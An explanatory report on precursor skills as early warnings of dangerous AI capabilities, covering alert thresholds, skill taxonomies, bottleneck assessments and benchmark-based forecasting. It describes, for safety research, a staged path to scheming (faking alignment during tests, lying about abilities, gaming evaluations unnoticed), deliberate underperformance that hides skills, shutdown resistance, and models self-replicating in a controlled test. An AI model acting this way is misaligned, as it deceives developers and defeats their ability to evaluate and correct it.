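# Precursor skills as early indicators of dangerous AI capabilities

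## What is a precursor skill, and how could it give early warning?

A precursor skill is an AI ability that does little harm in itself but that people expect to appear before a more dangerous one. Planning over many steps is an example, because a model that can't do it is unlikely to carry out an entire cyberattack on its own. If precursor skills do appear first, a developer can measure them in today's models to learn something about what next year's models may be able to do.

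A dangerous capability usually means an ability that could enable large-scale harm, either because a person misuses the system or because the system acts harmfully by itself. Developers test for one with a dangerous-capability evaluation, in which they give the model a task that stands in for part of the harm, such as breaking into a practice computer, and score the result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists the main test subjects as cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge; manipulation; deception; AI research; and autonomy. It describes the science behind these tests as "not fully mature". A good test also needs a baseline for comparison. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, focuses on the risk a model adds beyond the tools an actor already has.

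Testing for a dangerous capability itself can come too late, because filters against misuse and protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can take months to build. According to Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a developer that finds a dangerous capability before those safeguards exist should neither deploy the model nor store it. Storing it is risky because it could be stolen before release, as Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). Barnett and Thiergart argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that if a model pursues goals of its own, merely training it and using it inside the company could lead to a loss of control.

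The proposal to look for warning signs in weaker models goes back to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). The paper recommends that before a large training run, developers test models from earlier runs and smaller experimental models, try to forecast what the planned run will produce, and then test again at intervals during the run. A sufficiently worrying result should delay or pause the run. The paper doesn't separate precursors from dangerous capabilities. Its table of dangerous capabilities includes long-horizon planning and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is being tested), either of which could also be an early sign of something worse. An ability is a precursor only in relation to another ability, called its target, which it is meant to give warning of.

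Companies have built this idea into their safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards they will add at each level of danger. Mary Phuong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, explained in a talk that the company's tests should trigger some time before a capability becomes critical (Phuong (2024), in *Dangerous Capability Evals*). The company's framework describes "early warning evaluations" with an "alert threshold" (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025)). Barnett and Thiergart find that Anthropic's first policy also relies on a safety buffer, and that OpenAI's does so implicitly.

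### Four things that go by the name

*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) uses the term most strictly, defining a precursor as a component without which the larger ability is impossible. Its example is scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that the developer does not share. A system cannot reason about the need to undermine other people's oversight unless it can first reason that other people can affect it. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) adopts the term "but for" skills and calls for standards bodies to agree on a common list of them. This definition is attractive because an ability cannot appear before a skill it requires. But it leaves open how much later the ability will appear, and a model with one component may lack the others for years. A harm may also require a skill that the model itself does not need to have. Shevlane and colleagues note that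 the user, hired workers or other AI systems can sometimes supply a missing capability, so a model that plans badly may still contribute to an attack that a person plans.

Other precursors are easier versions of the target task. Phuong's team tested hacking with capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles people write for entertainment and training. She said the suite had plenty of easy challenges but none so hard that solving it would justify drastic action. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that a model that fails such tests is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous.

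Even a reassuring result depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart cite GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the buffer-overflow flaws (a common class of software bug) in a benchmark. With better tools, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them on repeated attempts. A developer who had only the first result would have wrongly concluded that the model lacked this ability.

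Some scores only correlate with the target capability. Newer models tend to do better at almost everything, so a mathematics score can rise before a hacking score does even if the two skills have no substantive connection. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares such scores to surrogate endpoints in medicine, which are measurements that stand in for the outcome that matters to the patient. A surrogate supports a claim about that outcome only if it predicts the outcome in the population concerned. A correlate can meet this condition, but a change in how developers train their models can end the correlation without warning. A correlate may also provide no information beyond what a general capability score provides.

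Researchers can look inside the network as well as at its behaviour. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random starting point, until each learned to continue a repeated sequence by copying it. In every run, an internal component that attends to the preceding token (a word or piece of a word) formed before the copying ability did. The median gap was 975 training steps, about 15% of the training. The study is a single-author preprint on two-layer networks. Researchers already understood the mechanism behind copying, but nobody has a comparable account of what happens inside a model that learns to attack a computer network.

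### What "before" can mean

Howe's "before" refers to steps within one training run. Phuong's team compared models in calendar order, running the same tests on successive Gemini models, and most scores rose by about 20% within two or three months. The small experimental models that Shevlane and colleagues want developers to study come "before" the large one in scale.

These orders can differ. A small model released this year may lack an ability that a large model had two years ago, which puts it earlier in scale but later in date. Barnett and Thiergart also point out that better algorithms, or improvements after training, can produce a dangerous capability with no increase in computing power. Evidence that a skill comes first in one order is therefore weak evidence that it comes first in another. The orders also use different units. A lead of about a hundred training steps might let a developer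 pause a run, but building a safeguard takes months.

Much of the worry about early warning comes from abilities that appear suddenly. *Emergence* is when larger or later models have an ability that was absent, or at chance level, in earlier ones. A *sharp transition* is a rise from near failure to near success over a small change in scale, training or date. Anderljung and colleagues describe how a model's overall error falls smoothly as computing power and data grow, while particular abilities, including modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, have improved abruptly. When the target ability develops this way, its score stays near zero until very late, so any warning has to come from another measurement.

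### Lead time, misses and false alarms

In a hypothetical example, a developer releases five models over 18 months and gives each two tests scored from 0 to 100, one of planning and one of carrying out a complete attack on a simulated network. The developer decides in advance that a planning score of 50 will raise the alarm and that an attack score of 50 will count as the target capability arriving.

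| Model | Month of release | Planning score | Attack score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 35 | 0 |
| C | 9 | 55 | 5 |
| D | 14 | 70 | 20 |
| E | 18 | 80 | 60 |

*Lead time* is the time between the alarm and the arrival. Model C sets off the alarm in month 9 and the target arrives with model E in month 18, so the lead time is nine months. A *miss* is an arrival without a prior alarm. If the developer had set the alarm level at 75, only model E would have set it off, on the day of the arrival, which is too late to be a warning. A *false alarm* is an alarm that no arrival follows. Model C would have raised one if attack scores had stalled permanently at 20. Lowering the alarm level makes misses less likely but false alarms more likely. At 30, model B would have set off the alarm and the lead time would have been thirteen months, but a level that low would also produce many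 false alarms.

A developer that picks the alarm level after seeing the table can make almost any rising score look predictive. False alarms are also hard to identify. Howe distinguishes training runs that stopped too early, and might have produced the ability with more training, from runs designed so that the ability could not form. An alarm is clearly false only in the second kind of run. Nobody can make this distinction for commercial models, so an alarm that has not come true by month 18 may just be early.

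### Two assumptions and three scenarios

In the invented table, the planning score rises first, and the gap is wide. Barnett and Thiergart, both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, doubt that developers can count on this. They argue that early warning assumes that precursors exist and can be measured, and that evaluators will detect them before the dangerous capability emerges. Both assumptions require a large enough gap in difficulty between the precursor and the dangerous capability.

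They describe three scenarios. In the intended one, the precursor appears well before the target, so a test that finds no precursor gives assurance until the next test, and the safeguards are ready when the target arrives. In the second, the precursor still comes first, but the gap is shorter than the interval between tests. The developer tests a model, finds nothing and continues to scale, and by the next test the model has both the precursor and the target ability. In the worst scenario there is no gap, because a third factor drives both abilities at once. That factor could be a breakthrough in training or a better method of elicitation, which can raise an existing model's scores on both abilities together.

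If the gap between the precursor skill and the dangerous ability is short, developers can test more often or set a lower alarm level, but no testing schedule helps if there is no gap. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart allow that a thorough test after training can still catch a sudden ability, and the developer can then withhold the model, provided nobody steals it. Such a test may come too late for a misaligned model, which might do damage during training or internal use.

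They call the assumptions behind precursor testing unjustifiable, but their argument shows only that a gap between precursor and target isn't guaranteed. They don't count how often gaps occur or present a series of precursor and target scores. The no-gap scenario is also a bigger problem for some precursors than for others. A precursor that the target requires can at worst appear at the same time as the target, but one that merely correlates with the target can easily appear after it if a third factor improves the target. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists how often precursors come first in practice as an open question in an underdeveloped area of research.

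### The value of an imperfect warning

One reply is that a warning can be useful without any guarantee, so long as its users know how often it errs. Kaur, who works at a security company, illustrates this with hypothetical rates for red-team tests (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour). Suppose a test triggers on 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. An alarm then multiplies the odds of danger by nine, and the absence of an alarm divides them by nine. If one model in ten is dangerous to begin with, an alarm raises the chance of danger to one half, which may well justify starting work on safeguards even though half of the alarms will be false. If the test instead triggers on 85% of harmless models, an alarm raises the odds by only about 6%, although the test still catches 90% of dangerous models. For any test, the share of dangerous models it catches is not enough to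 show how informative an alarm is.

In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) similarly model the chance that tests miss a dangerous capability. They place the danger of AI systems on a scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5, and assume that systems climb one level per time step. The chance that tests never detect the crossing is *e*^(−*S*), where *S* is the sum of the tests' sensitivity at each level above the threshold. With a sensitivity of 0.5 throughout, *S* is 2.5 and the chance of a miss is about 8%; crossings that are detected are detected 1.5 steps late on average. If evaluators run out of hard tests, so that sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, *S* falls to 0.9 and the chance of a miss rises to about 40%. A lower threshold reduces the chance of a miss, because systems then face more tests after crossing it. The numbers are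 again illustrative, and the model assumes that tests never raise a false alarm.

The reply therefore depends on the error rates, which are largely missing for advanced models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that established methods cannot give high-confidence estimates of a model's worst-case risks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) accordingly holds that indicators can structure a continuing assessment but should not trigger a response automatically. Measuring the error rates would require following an indicator through many cases in which a capability appeared and many in which it did not. Howe could do this with small networks, and created 33 runs in which the ability could not form in order to count false alarms. In one set of ten, the training text rewarded the precursor for its own sake, and the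 precursor formed every time, producing ten false alarms. Commercial models provide few cases in which a dangerous capability appeared, and few in which it clearly failed to appear.

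## How are precursor skills chosen for a particular danger?

Most methods for choosing precursors start from the danger and work backwards. Experts list the skills a system would need before it could have the dangerous capability, then the skills each of those requires, and continue until they reach skills simple enough to test. Matteo Pistillo and Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for scheming, set out this method in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*. They drew on event-tree analysis, which nuclear safety engineers use to map the chains of events that could lead to an accident.

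Their example is a thief who wants to empty a vault. The thief needs to be a competent locksmith, which takes precision, good hand-eye coordination, skill with tools and knowledge of how locks work. At a more basic level, the thief must be able to see or feel the vault and hold a tool. All of these are "but for" skills, though some are much more specific to burglary than others. Most people have good hand-eye coordination, so it does little to identify a burglar.

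Pistillo and Stix therefore also put the skills in order. They sort them into zones that run towards a red line, meaning a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. A skill in a later zone cannot exist without its precursors in earlier ones, so a developer can see roughly how many steps remain. Their illustration is scheming. It starts from two broad abilities, reasoning about oneself and achieving goals, and the other entries run from the furthest from scheming to the closest:

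| Step | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Reason that oversight might apply to it, that others can affect it, and that it can influence them |
| 2 | Reason about the exact oversight others have over it, about how its goals differ from theirs, and about pursuing its goals covertly |
| 3 | Reason that discovery would make success less likely, and that it needs to undermine oversight |
| 4 | Achieve goals covertly, lie about its abilities, and fake agreement with its developer's aims during tests |
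| 5 | Achieve goals covertly and fake agreement even under strong oversight |
| 6 | Game evaluations without anyone noticing |

The chain is only a sketch, and Pistillo and Stix suggest that a fuller version would be a network, with arrows showing which skill leads to which. The later steps overlap with scheming itself. A system that achieves its goals covertly and lies about them is already doing most of what "scheming" means, so a positive result at step 4 is closer to detecting scheming than to warning of it. Steps 1 to 3 would give earlier notice but are much weaker evidence. Every step describes an ability, so a system with no goal that conflicts with its developer's could reach step 6 and never scheme.

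In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus*, Pistillo proposes extending this treatment to every high-impact capability. Companies would treat the precursors as "penultimate redlines" and commit in advance to the safeguards each one triggers. He argues that precursors would be clearer than the thresholds companies had written for themselves. OpenAI's 2023 framework, for example, referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a phrase whose meaning observers could reasonably disagree about.

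Pistillo also addresses the main objections. People may understand AI capabilities too poorly to produce a complete list, experts may never agree on what belongs in it, and an international standard usually takes about three years to develop, and the models would change in that time. He replies that companies could start with the precursors experts already agree on and leave standards bodies to refine the list later. This plan deals with the delay better than with the risk of error. If the list omits a real precursor, developers lose one source of warning. If it wrongly includes a skill that the target capability does not require, they may conclude that a model without that skill is safe.

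### How developers and governments break down autonomy

The safety policies that AI companies had in late 2024 suggest how hard agreement would be. Pistillo and Stix compare the skills that three companies associated with dangerous autonomy, roughly the ability of a model to survive and act in the world without human help. Anthropic listed eight:

- navigating computer systems
- designing and carrying out coherent strategies
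- accumulating resources
- surviving in the real world
- resisting shutdown
- replicating itself
- exploiting software vulnerabilities
- deceiving humans

OpenAI listed seven skills, including resource acquisition, self-replication and adapting to attempts at shutdown, but also self-improvement and general problem solving. Google DeepMind listed only two, acquiring resources and sustaining additional copies of the model.

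All three lists therefore include resources and some form of replication, but not all the other entries are "but for" skills. A model could probably copy itself to a rented server without deceiving anyone, so deception would be helpful for autonomy but not necessary. Problem solving is probably necessary, but it is too general to reveal much about autonomy in particular.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* divides its autonomy tasks into simplified AI research, simplified self-replication, and precursors, which it defines as "skills upstream of hazardous capabilities". Anthropic and OpenAI treated self-replication as a step towards autonomy, whereas the Institute measures it as a risk area in its own right. The report draws on two years of government-led testing, according to the Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The best models completed software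 tasks that take a person an hour with a success rate above 40%, up from less than 5% in late 2023. Self-replication scores also rose quickly, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. In a later test by the nonprofit Palisade Research, some models copied themselves to another machine on a controlled network, although an outside security expert doubted that this would work as well on a monitored corporate network (Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*).

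Measuring precursors alongside a simplified version of the target lets researchers check which rises first. But the Institute's published chart plots the best score any model had achieved by each date, so the best precursor score and the best replication score may come from different models. To learn whether replication requires the precursors, researchers would need both scores for each model.

### Bottlenecks

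Companies also choose skills by asking what stops people from causing harm today. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes this practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. In a bottleneck assessment, domain experts study past cases and identify the barriers an attacker would find hardest to overcome. If they believe novices fail to make biological weapons because they lack laboratory skills, assessors test whether a model can help a novice carry out laboratory protocols. Other bottlenecks are operational, such as avoiding detection and attribution after a cyberattack.

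In this approach, the missing skill belongs to the attacker, while in Pistillo and Stix's taxonomy it belongs to the AI system. A model can remove a laboratory bottleneck if its advice is good enough for a person to do the physical work. The approach therefore suits misuse well, but it fits scheming less well because there may be no human attacker to help.

The approach also includes a way to set difficulty, which Pistillo and Stix's zones lack. Assessors usually compare the model with human experts, such as medical professionals on virology troubleshooting questions, or with expert solutions to research engineering tasks. If a novice using the model still performs well below expert level, assessors can conclude that the bottleneck remains. The Frontier Model Forum notes that this assumes the risk becomes unacceptable only near expert level. When assessors have data from a realistic simulation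 of the whole attack, they can instead look for the score on the narrow test that correlates with success in the simulation. Otherwise they rely on expert judgment and add a safety margin.

A developer can conclude that the risk is low if even one bottleneck remains. If a model overcomes every bottleneck the experts have identified, the developer may add precautionary safeguards or run a full simulation. Checking bottlenecks first can avoid expensive simulations, but a model's safety may then depend on the experts having been right about a single bottleneck.

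### The European list

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives companies a broad list of capabilities to consider. Independent experts wrote the Code, which was published on 10 July 2025. Companies can choose to follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

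That chapter, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists fourteen capabilities as potential sources of systemic risk. Three of them match common precursors closely:

- "capabilities of long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising"
- "capabilities of self-reasoning", with the ability to know whether it is being evaluated as one example
- "capabilities to use tools", including computer use

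The Code puts these skills in the same list as offensive cyber capabilities and weapons capabilities, and does not call them precursors. It does not rank or score the items in the list, or claim that particular skills lead to particular dangers. Of the three skills, only self-reasoning reappears in the Code's descriptions of specific risks, as one possible source of a loss of control.

The Code does make two distinctions that a list of precursors needs. It separates capabilities from propensities, such as a tendency to resist changes to the model's goals. This helps because a system able to scheme may have no inclination to do so. The Code also lists access to tools separately from the ability to use them. A model may be able to operate a web browser long before anyone gives it one, and if only access is missing, a developer can quickly add it by changing the product.

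### Testing whether a skill is necessary

The claim that a target requires a precursor has a testable consequence, which is that no system should show the target without the precursor. Only one of the four possible combinations contradicts the claim:

| | Target present | Target absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Precursor present** | Consistent | Consistent |
| **Precursor absent** | Contradicts the claim | Consistent |

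A single clear case of a model that has the dangerous capability without the proposed precursor shows that the precursor isn't necessary, but many agreeing cases may mean very little. For example, every model that can attack a computer network can also process text, but text processing is useless as a warning sign because every language model can do it. The informative cases are models that lack the proposed precursor and fail at the dangerous task even after testers have tried hard to get them to succeed.

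Most skills also come in degrees, so the claim has to include a level. Suppose four models complete a simulated attack, with planning scores of 62, 70, 74 and 85. The lowest score, 62, gives a rough estimate of the minimum the attack requires, but a fifth model could succeed with a score of 45. Each new success can only lower the observed minimum or leave it unchanged. When few models have succeeded, the observed minimum is therefore likely to be too high, and a developer who relies on it could wrongly rule out a model that can complete the attack.

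A skill isn't necessary for a danger if there is another way to reach the same result. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of experts who agree that thinking up new biological threats is a bottleneck. A model that fails at this may still help an attacker in ways that nobody tested. This problem is especially likely when the list of skills is based on how people do the task. A human hacker plans carefully because attempts take time, but a model that can make thousands of quick attempts might replace some of the planning with trial and error.

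The missing skill can also come from outside the model, as Shevlane and colleagues noted. The Forum describes how an adversary could combine a model that is good at generating ideas with one that is good at working out the details, and so get past bottlenecks that neither could get past alone. Better tools can have the same effect, as they did for GPT-4 Turbo. One response is to apply the necessity claim to the model, tools and user together. This is more accurate, but testers can't try every combination, and some of the tools don't exist yet. The Forum suggests that developers leave a margin for better techniques or treat results as valid only for a limited time.

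Finally, a test can miss a skill that the model has. Safety training can make a model refuse questions it could answer, so some developers keep versions with fewer refusals for testing. Under the EU Code, companies should draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could, and test it with the tools it will have in use. Deliberate underperformance is a harder problem. A system at step 4 of Pistillo and Stix's chain can lie about its abilities, so it could also hide the skills in steps 1 to 3. Tests of those earlier skills are most trustworthy before the system reaches step 4.

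These failures make the necessity test less decisive in practice than in logic. When a model shows the target without the precursor, a defender of the precursor can always blame the measurement. Developers can limit this by fixing the test and the passing score in advance. The Forum reports that some companies write down their methods beforehand, but adds that evaluators often discover flaws in a test only while running it, so a strict commitment may sometimes be undesirable.

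### Why necessity gives no date

Even a precursor that passes every test indicates only that the dangerous capability cannot come before it. If an attack requires five skills and a model has four, those four can't be used to predict when it will gain the fifth. The most basic skills tend to appear earliest because many ordinary tasks require them, and developers work hard to improve planning and tool use for commercial reasons. A model may also have every required skill and still fail to combine them reliably. For some harms, the remaining obstacle is outside the model, such as restricted access to hazardous materials.

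Choosing a precursor, like choosing an alarm level, is therefore a compromise, because skills farther from the red line give earlier warning but raise more false alarms. Pistillo and Stix's zones put skills in order but don't estimate the distance between them, so they don't determine which precursor to use. A model might move from step 2 to step 3 within weeks, or it might never reach step 3.

To estimate that distance, researchers would need to record when successive models acquired each precursor and when they acquired the target. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that nobody can yet reliably predict how a particular benchmark improvement will translate into real-world capability. For example, the AI Security Institute found that models' success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% to over 40% in about two years. This shows how quickly the skill is improving, but forecasting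 self-replication would also require knowing the success rate needed for self-replication.

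## Do general capability scores forecast specific abilities?

Newer models tend to do better at almost everything, so researchers assessing whether a precursor skill predicts a dangerous capability first need to know how well general capability alone predicts it. General scores are much easier to obtain, because most models are given the standard tests and few are tested for dangerous capabilities.

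### Why benchmark scores move together

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Time explains only part of this correlation. Epoch AI cautions that correlations rise when a benchmark's results cover a long period, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. But *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that all 28 pairs among eight benchmarks correlated positively, with a mean of 0.82, and that every correlation stayed positive after the linear time trend was removed.

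Principal component analysis summarises such a pattern. It starts from a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the columns that spreads the models out the most, and each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. When all the benchmarks correlate positively, the first component is close to an average of them, and researchers interpret it as a *general capability factor*, a single dimension that accounts for most differences between models. If *T* standardised benchmarks all correlate with each other at *r*, the first component accounts for a share (1 + (*T* − 1)*r*)/*T* of the variance. For ten benchmarks, that share is 71% if the correlation is 0.68 and 10% if they are unrelated.

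Real data give similar figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis, a related method, to 156 models and ten benchmarks, and a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. But the factor depends on which tests the analysis includes. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the factor gave more than twice as much weight to tests of knowledge and reasoning as to a programming test. A factor built mostly from exam questions may therefore predict hacking ability poorly.

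### From general scores to a new task

Ordinary scaling laws relate a model's performance to the computing power used to train it. They work within one family of models, and most families have only three to five members. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) presents a way to combine many families.

1. **Benchmarks to factors.** They took the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The first principal component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance and the first three for about 97%. Each model *m* then has three capability numbers, written together as *S*ₘ.
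2. **Factors to compute.** Within a family *f*, capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute *C*: *S*ₘ ≈ *θ*_f log(*C*ₘ) + *ν*_f. The families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capability.
3. **Factors to a new task.** Accuracy on the new task follows a logistic curve, accuracy ≈ *σ*(*β*·*S*ₘ + *α*), where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)). Researchers estimate *α* and the weights *β* from weaker models and then apply the curve to stronger ones.

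The logistic curve can make steady progress look sudden. As *x* rises in equal steps from −4 to −2, 0 and 2, accuracy goes from 2% to 12%, 50% and 88%. A researcher with only a few models might mistake this smooth but steep curve for a jump.

Ruan and colleagues tested this on four tasks that other researchers had labelled emergent, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. By default they fitted the curve to 47 models with no more training compute than Llama-2-7B, a small open model from 2023, and used it to predict 30 larger ones. The predictions were accurate and clearly better than those from compute alone. For two arithmetic tasks they had to lower the cutoff to a quarter of that level, because the original set contained models with near-perfect scores. The method also needs some models that score slightly above chance, because there is no slope to fit if every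 model scores zero.

They also predicted how well models would act as agents, meaning systems that take a series of actions to complete a task. Using results from weaker models, they accurately predicted GPT-4's and Claude 2's scores on one set of agent tasks and GPT-4's score on another. Programming ability weighed heavily in both predictions. The result was encouraging in 2024, but it rests on only two held-out models.

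A better test uses models that did not exist when the researchers fitted the curve. Ruan and colleagues registered their predictions in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions for the emergent tasks held up, although four months is a short period.

The main limitation for early warning is that a new model must already exist and have benchmark scores before anyone can place it on the curve. The method can spare a developer an expensive test, but it gives little advance warning. A developer could use step 2 to estimate the scores from planned compute, but only if the new model turns compute into capability as efficiently as its predecessors.

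Later work has also found weaknesses in observational scaling laws. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), they had an average test error of 1.473 on 19 held-out tasks, compared with 1.156 for an alternative model of capabilities. Missing data are another problem. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks, but 77% of the scores are missing, compared with less than 5% in Ruan and colleagues' tables.

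### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index copes better with missing scores. Its method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give each model a capability *C*ₘ and each benchmark a difficulty *D*_b and a slope *α*_b, and choose the values that best fit this equation:

score(*m*, *b*) = *σ*(*α*_b(*C*ₘ − *D*_b))

The study's equation gives a model a score of 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The study estimates GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 2.0 and slope 3, the equation gives GPT-4 a score of 23% and GPT-5 a score of 88%. The method can compare two models that took different tests, provided that other models link those tests. The study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.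 Epoch AI's index applies the same method to newer data on a different numerical scale. Epoch AI also publishes curves that convert an index value into an expected score on each benchmark.

For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the equation accounts for 81% of the variation on average. It also tracks time horizons, the length of tasks a model can complete, better than most single benchmarks. The 81% was calculated on the same scores used to fit the equation, so it doesn't measure forecasting accuracy.

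The remaining errors are partly systematic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while some Claude models did worse than predicted on a test that uses images. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls the second dimension "Claudiness" after this profile of strong coding and weaker vision and mathematics. A developer who relied on the index alone could underestimate how well a model that specializes in coding can exploit software.

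Some abilities correlate only loosely with the index. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tested 31 models on predicting events in simulated worlds and found a rank correlation of 0.63 between the models' scores and the index at the shortest forecasting range. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) found that models with higher index values did worse on some forecasts. The study controlled for each model's developer, and the pattern also appeared among OpenAI's models alone.

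The index can also miss a change of pace. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gain about 0.55 capability units a year. But a forecast made in September 2024 from the earlier trend would have been slightly too low for the following year, because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived soon afterwards. Ho and colleagues chose that date as the worst case. In simulations, their method detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months under moderate noise. It also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations without any acceleration. They recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

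### Forecasting agents a year ahead

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six methods for predicting models' benchmark scores before the models exist. Each method starts from either training compute or release date. It then either predicts the benchmark score directly or first predicts a general measure of capability and uses that to predict the score. The general measure is either the first principal component or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers.

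They tested the methods on 38 past models and six benchmarks by fitting each method to earlier models and predicting the best models of the next period. These were the average errors, on a scale where 0.10 is ten percentage points:

| General measure | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| First principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

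Forecasting through a general measure reduced the error in three of four cases. The principal component did best, but many leading models lacked the scores it requires, so the team used release dates and Arena ratings for its forecasts. The forecasts covered SWE-bench Verified; Cybench, a set of hacking challenges; and RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering on which a score of 1 matches human experts.

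| Benchmark | Simple agent, January 2026 | Best agents, January 2026 | Expected date of a strong score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | 1 in December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

The dates for the first two benchmarks assume the best agents. Agents' scores vary widely with elicitation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the team's simple software and 62% with the best public software.

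These forecasts are difficult to score. The simple-agent figures apply to one setup, with a limit of 50 messages, so checking them requires running 2026 models in that setup. The 87% for SWE-bench Verified can be compared with public results, but the benchmark turned out to be unreliable. OpenAI audited it in February 2026, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit examined 138 problems that models often failed, just over a quarter of the benchmark, and found that at least 59% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI has rated the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified* since September 2026.

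The audit implies that about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems have faulty tests. A model that scores 87% fails only 65 problems, so it must pass at least 17 of the faulty ones, which is easier if it has already seen the expected solution. A score near 87% would therefore have been weak evidence that the forecast of software skill was right. Cybench and RE-Bench don't have this fault, but their forecasts have intervals of three and almost eight years, which are too wide for scheduling work on safeguards.

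Pimpale and colleagues expected their forecasts to be too low, because they fitted them mostly to models that predate reasoning models. Some of their backtests also covered only two months, so an error of eight or nine percentage points in those tests is weak evidence of how large the error would be a year ahead.

### When the relationship breaks

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study that predicted task performance from pretraining loss, a model's average error when predicting text. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, it got worse with scale, changed direction, showed no trend, was noisy or jumped abruptly.

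Small experimental choices could also change the result. Two groups trained models on the same text collection, but performance on one common-sense test rose and fell irregularly in one group's experiments and followed a clean trend in the other's. In some comparisons, measuring loss on computer code instead of web text reversed which training data looked better.

Ruan and colleagues used benchmark scores rather than loss as their predictor, so this doesn't directly contradict their findings. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that loss does correspond to capability when the pretraining data stay the same. That condition can hold when a developer compares small and large versions of one model, but it usually doesn't when someone compares this year's models with next year's.

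New models' scores are also harder to predict from benchmarks. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) used older models to choose five benchmarks, then predicted newer models' scores on the rest. On HELM Lite, a collection of language-model tests, predictions were less accurate for new models than for randomly chosen ones, but only after correcting for the new models' average scores. Without that correction, a method can look accurate because it captures the difference between old and new models, even if it is poor at telling the new models apart. A government deciding which of this year's models needs stronger safeguards needs a method that can tell them apart.

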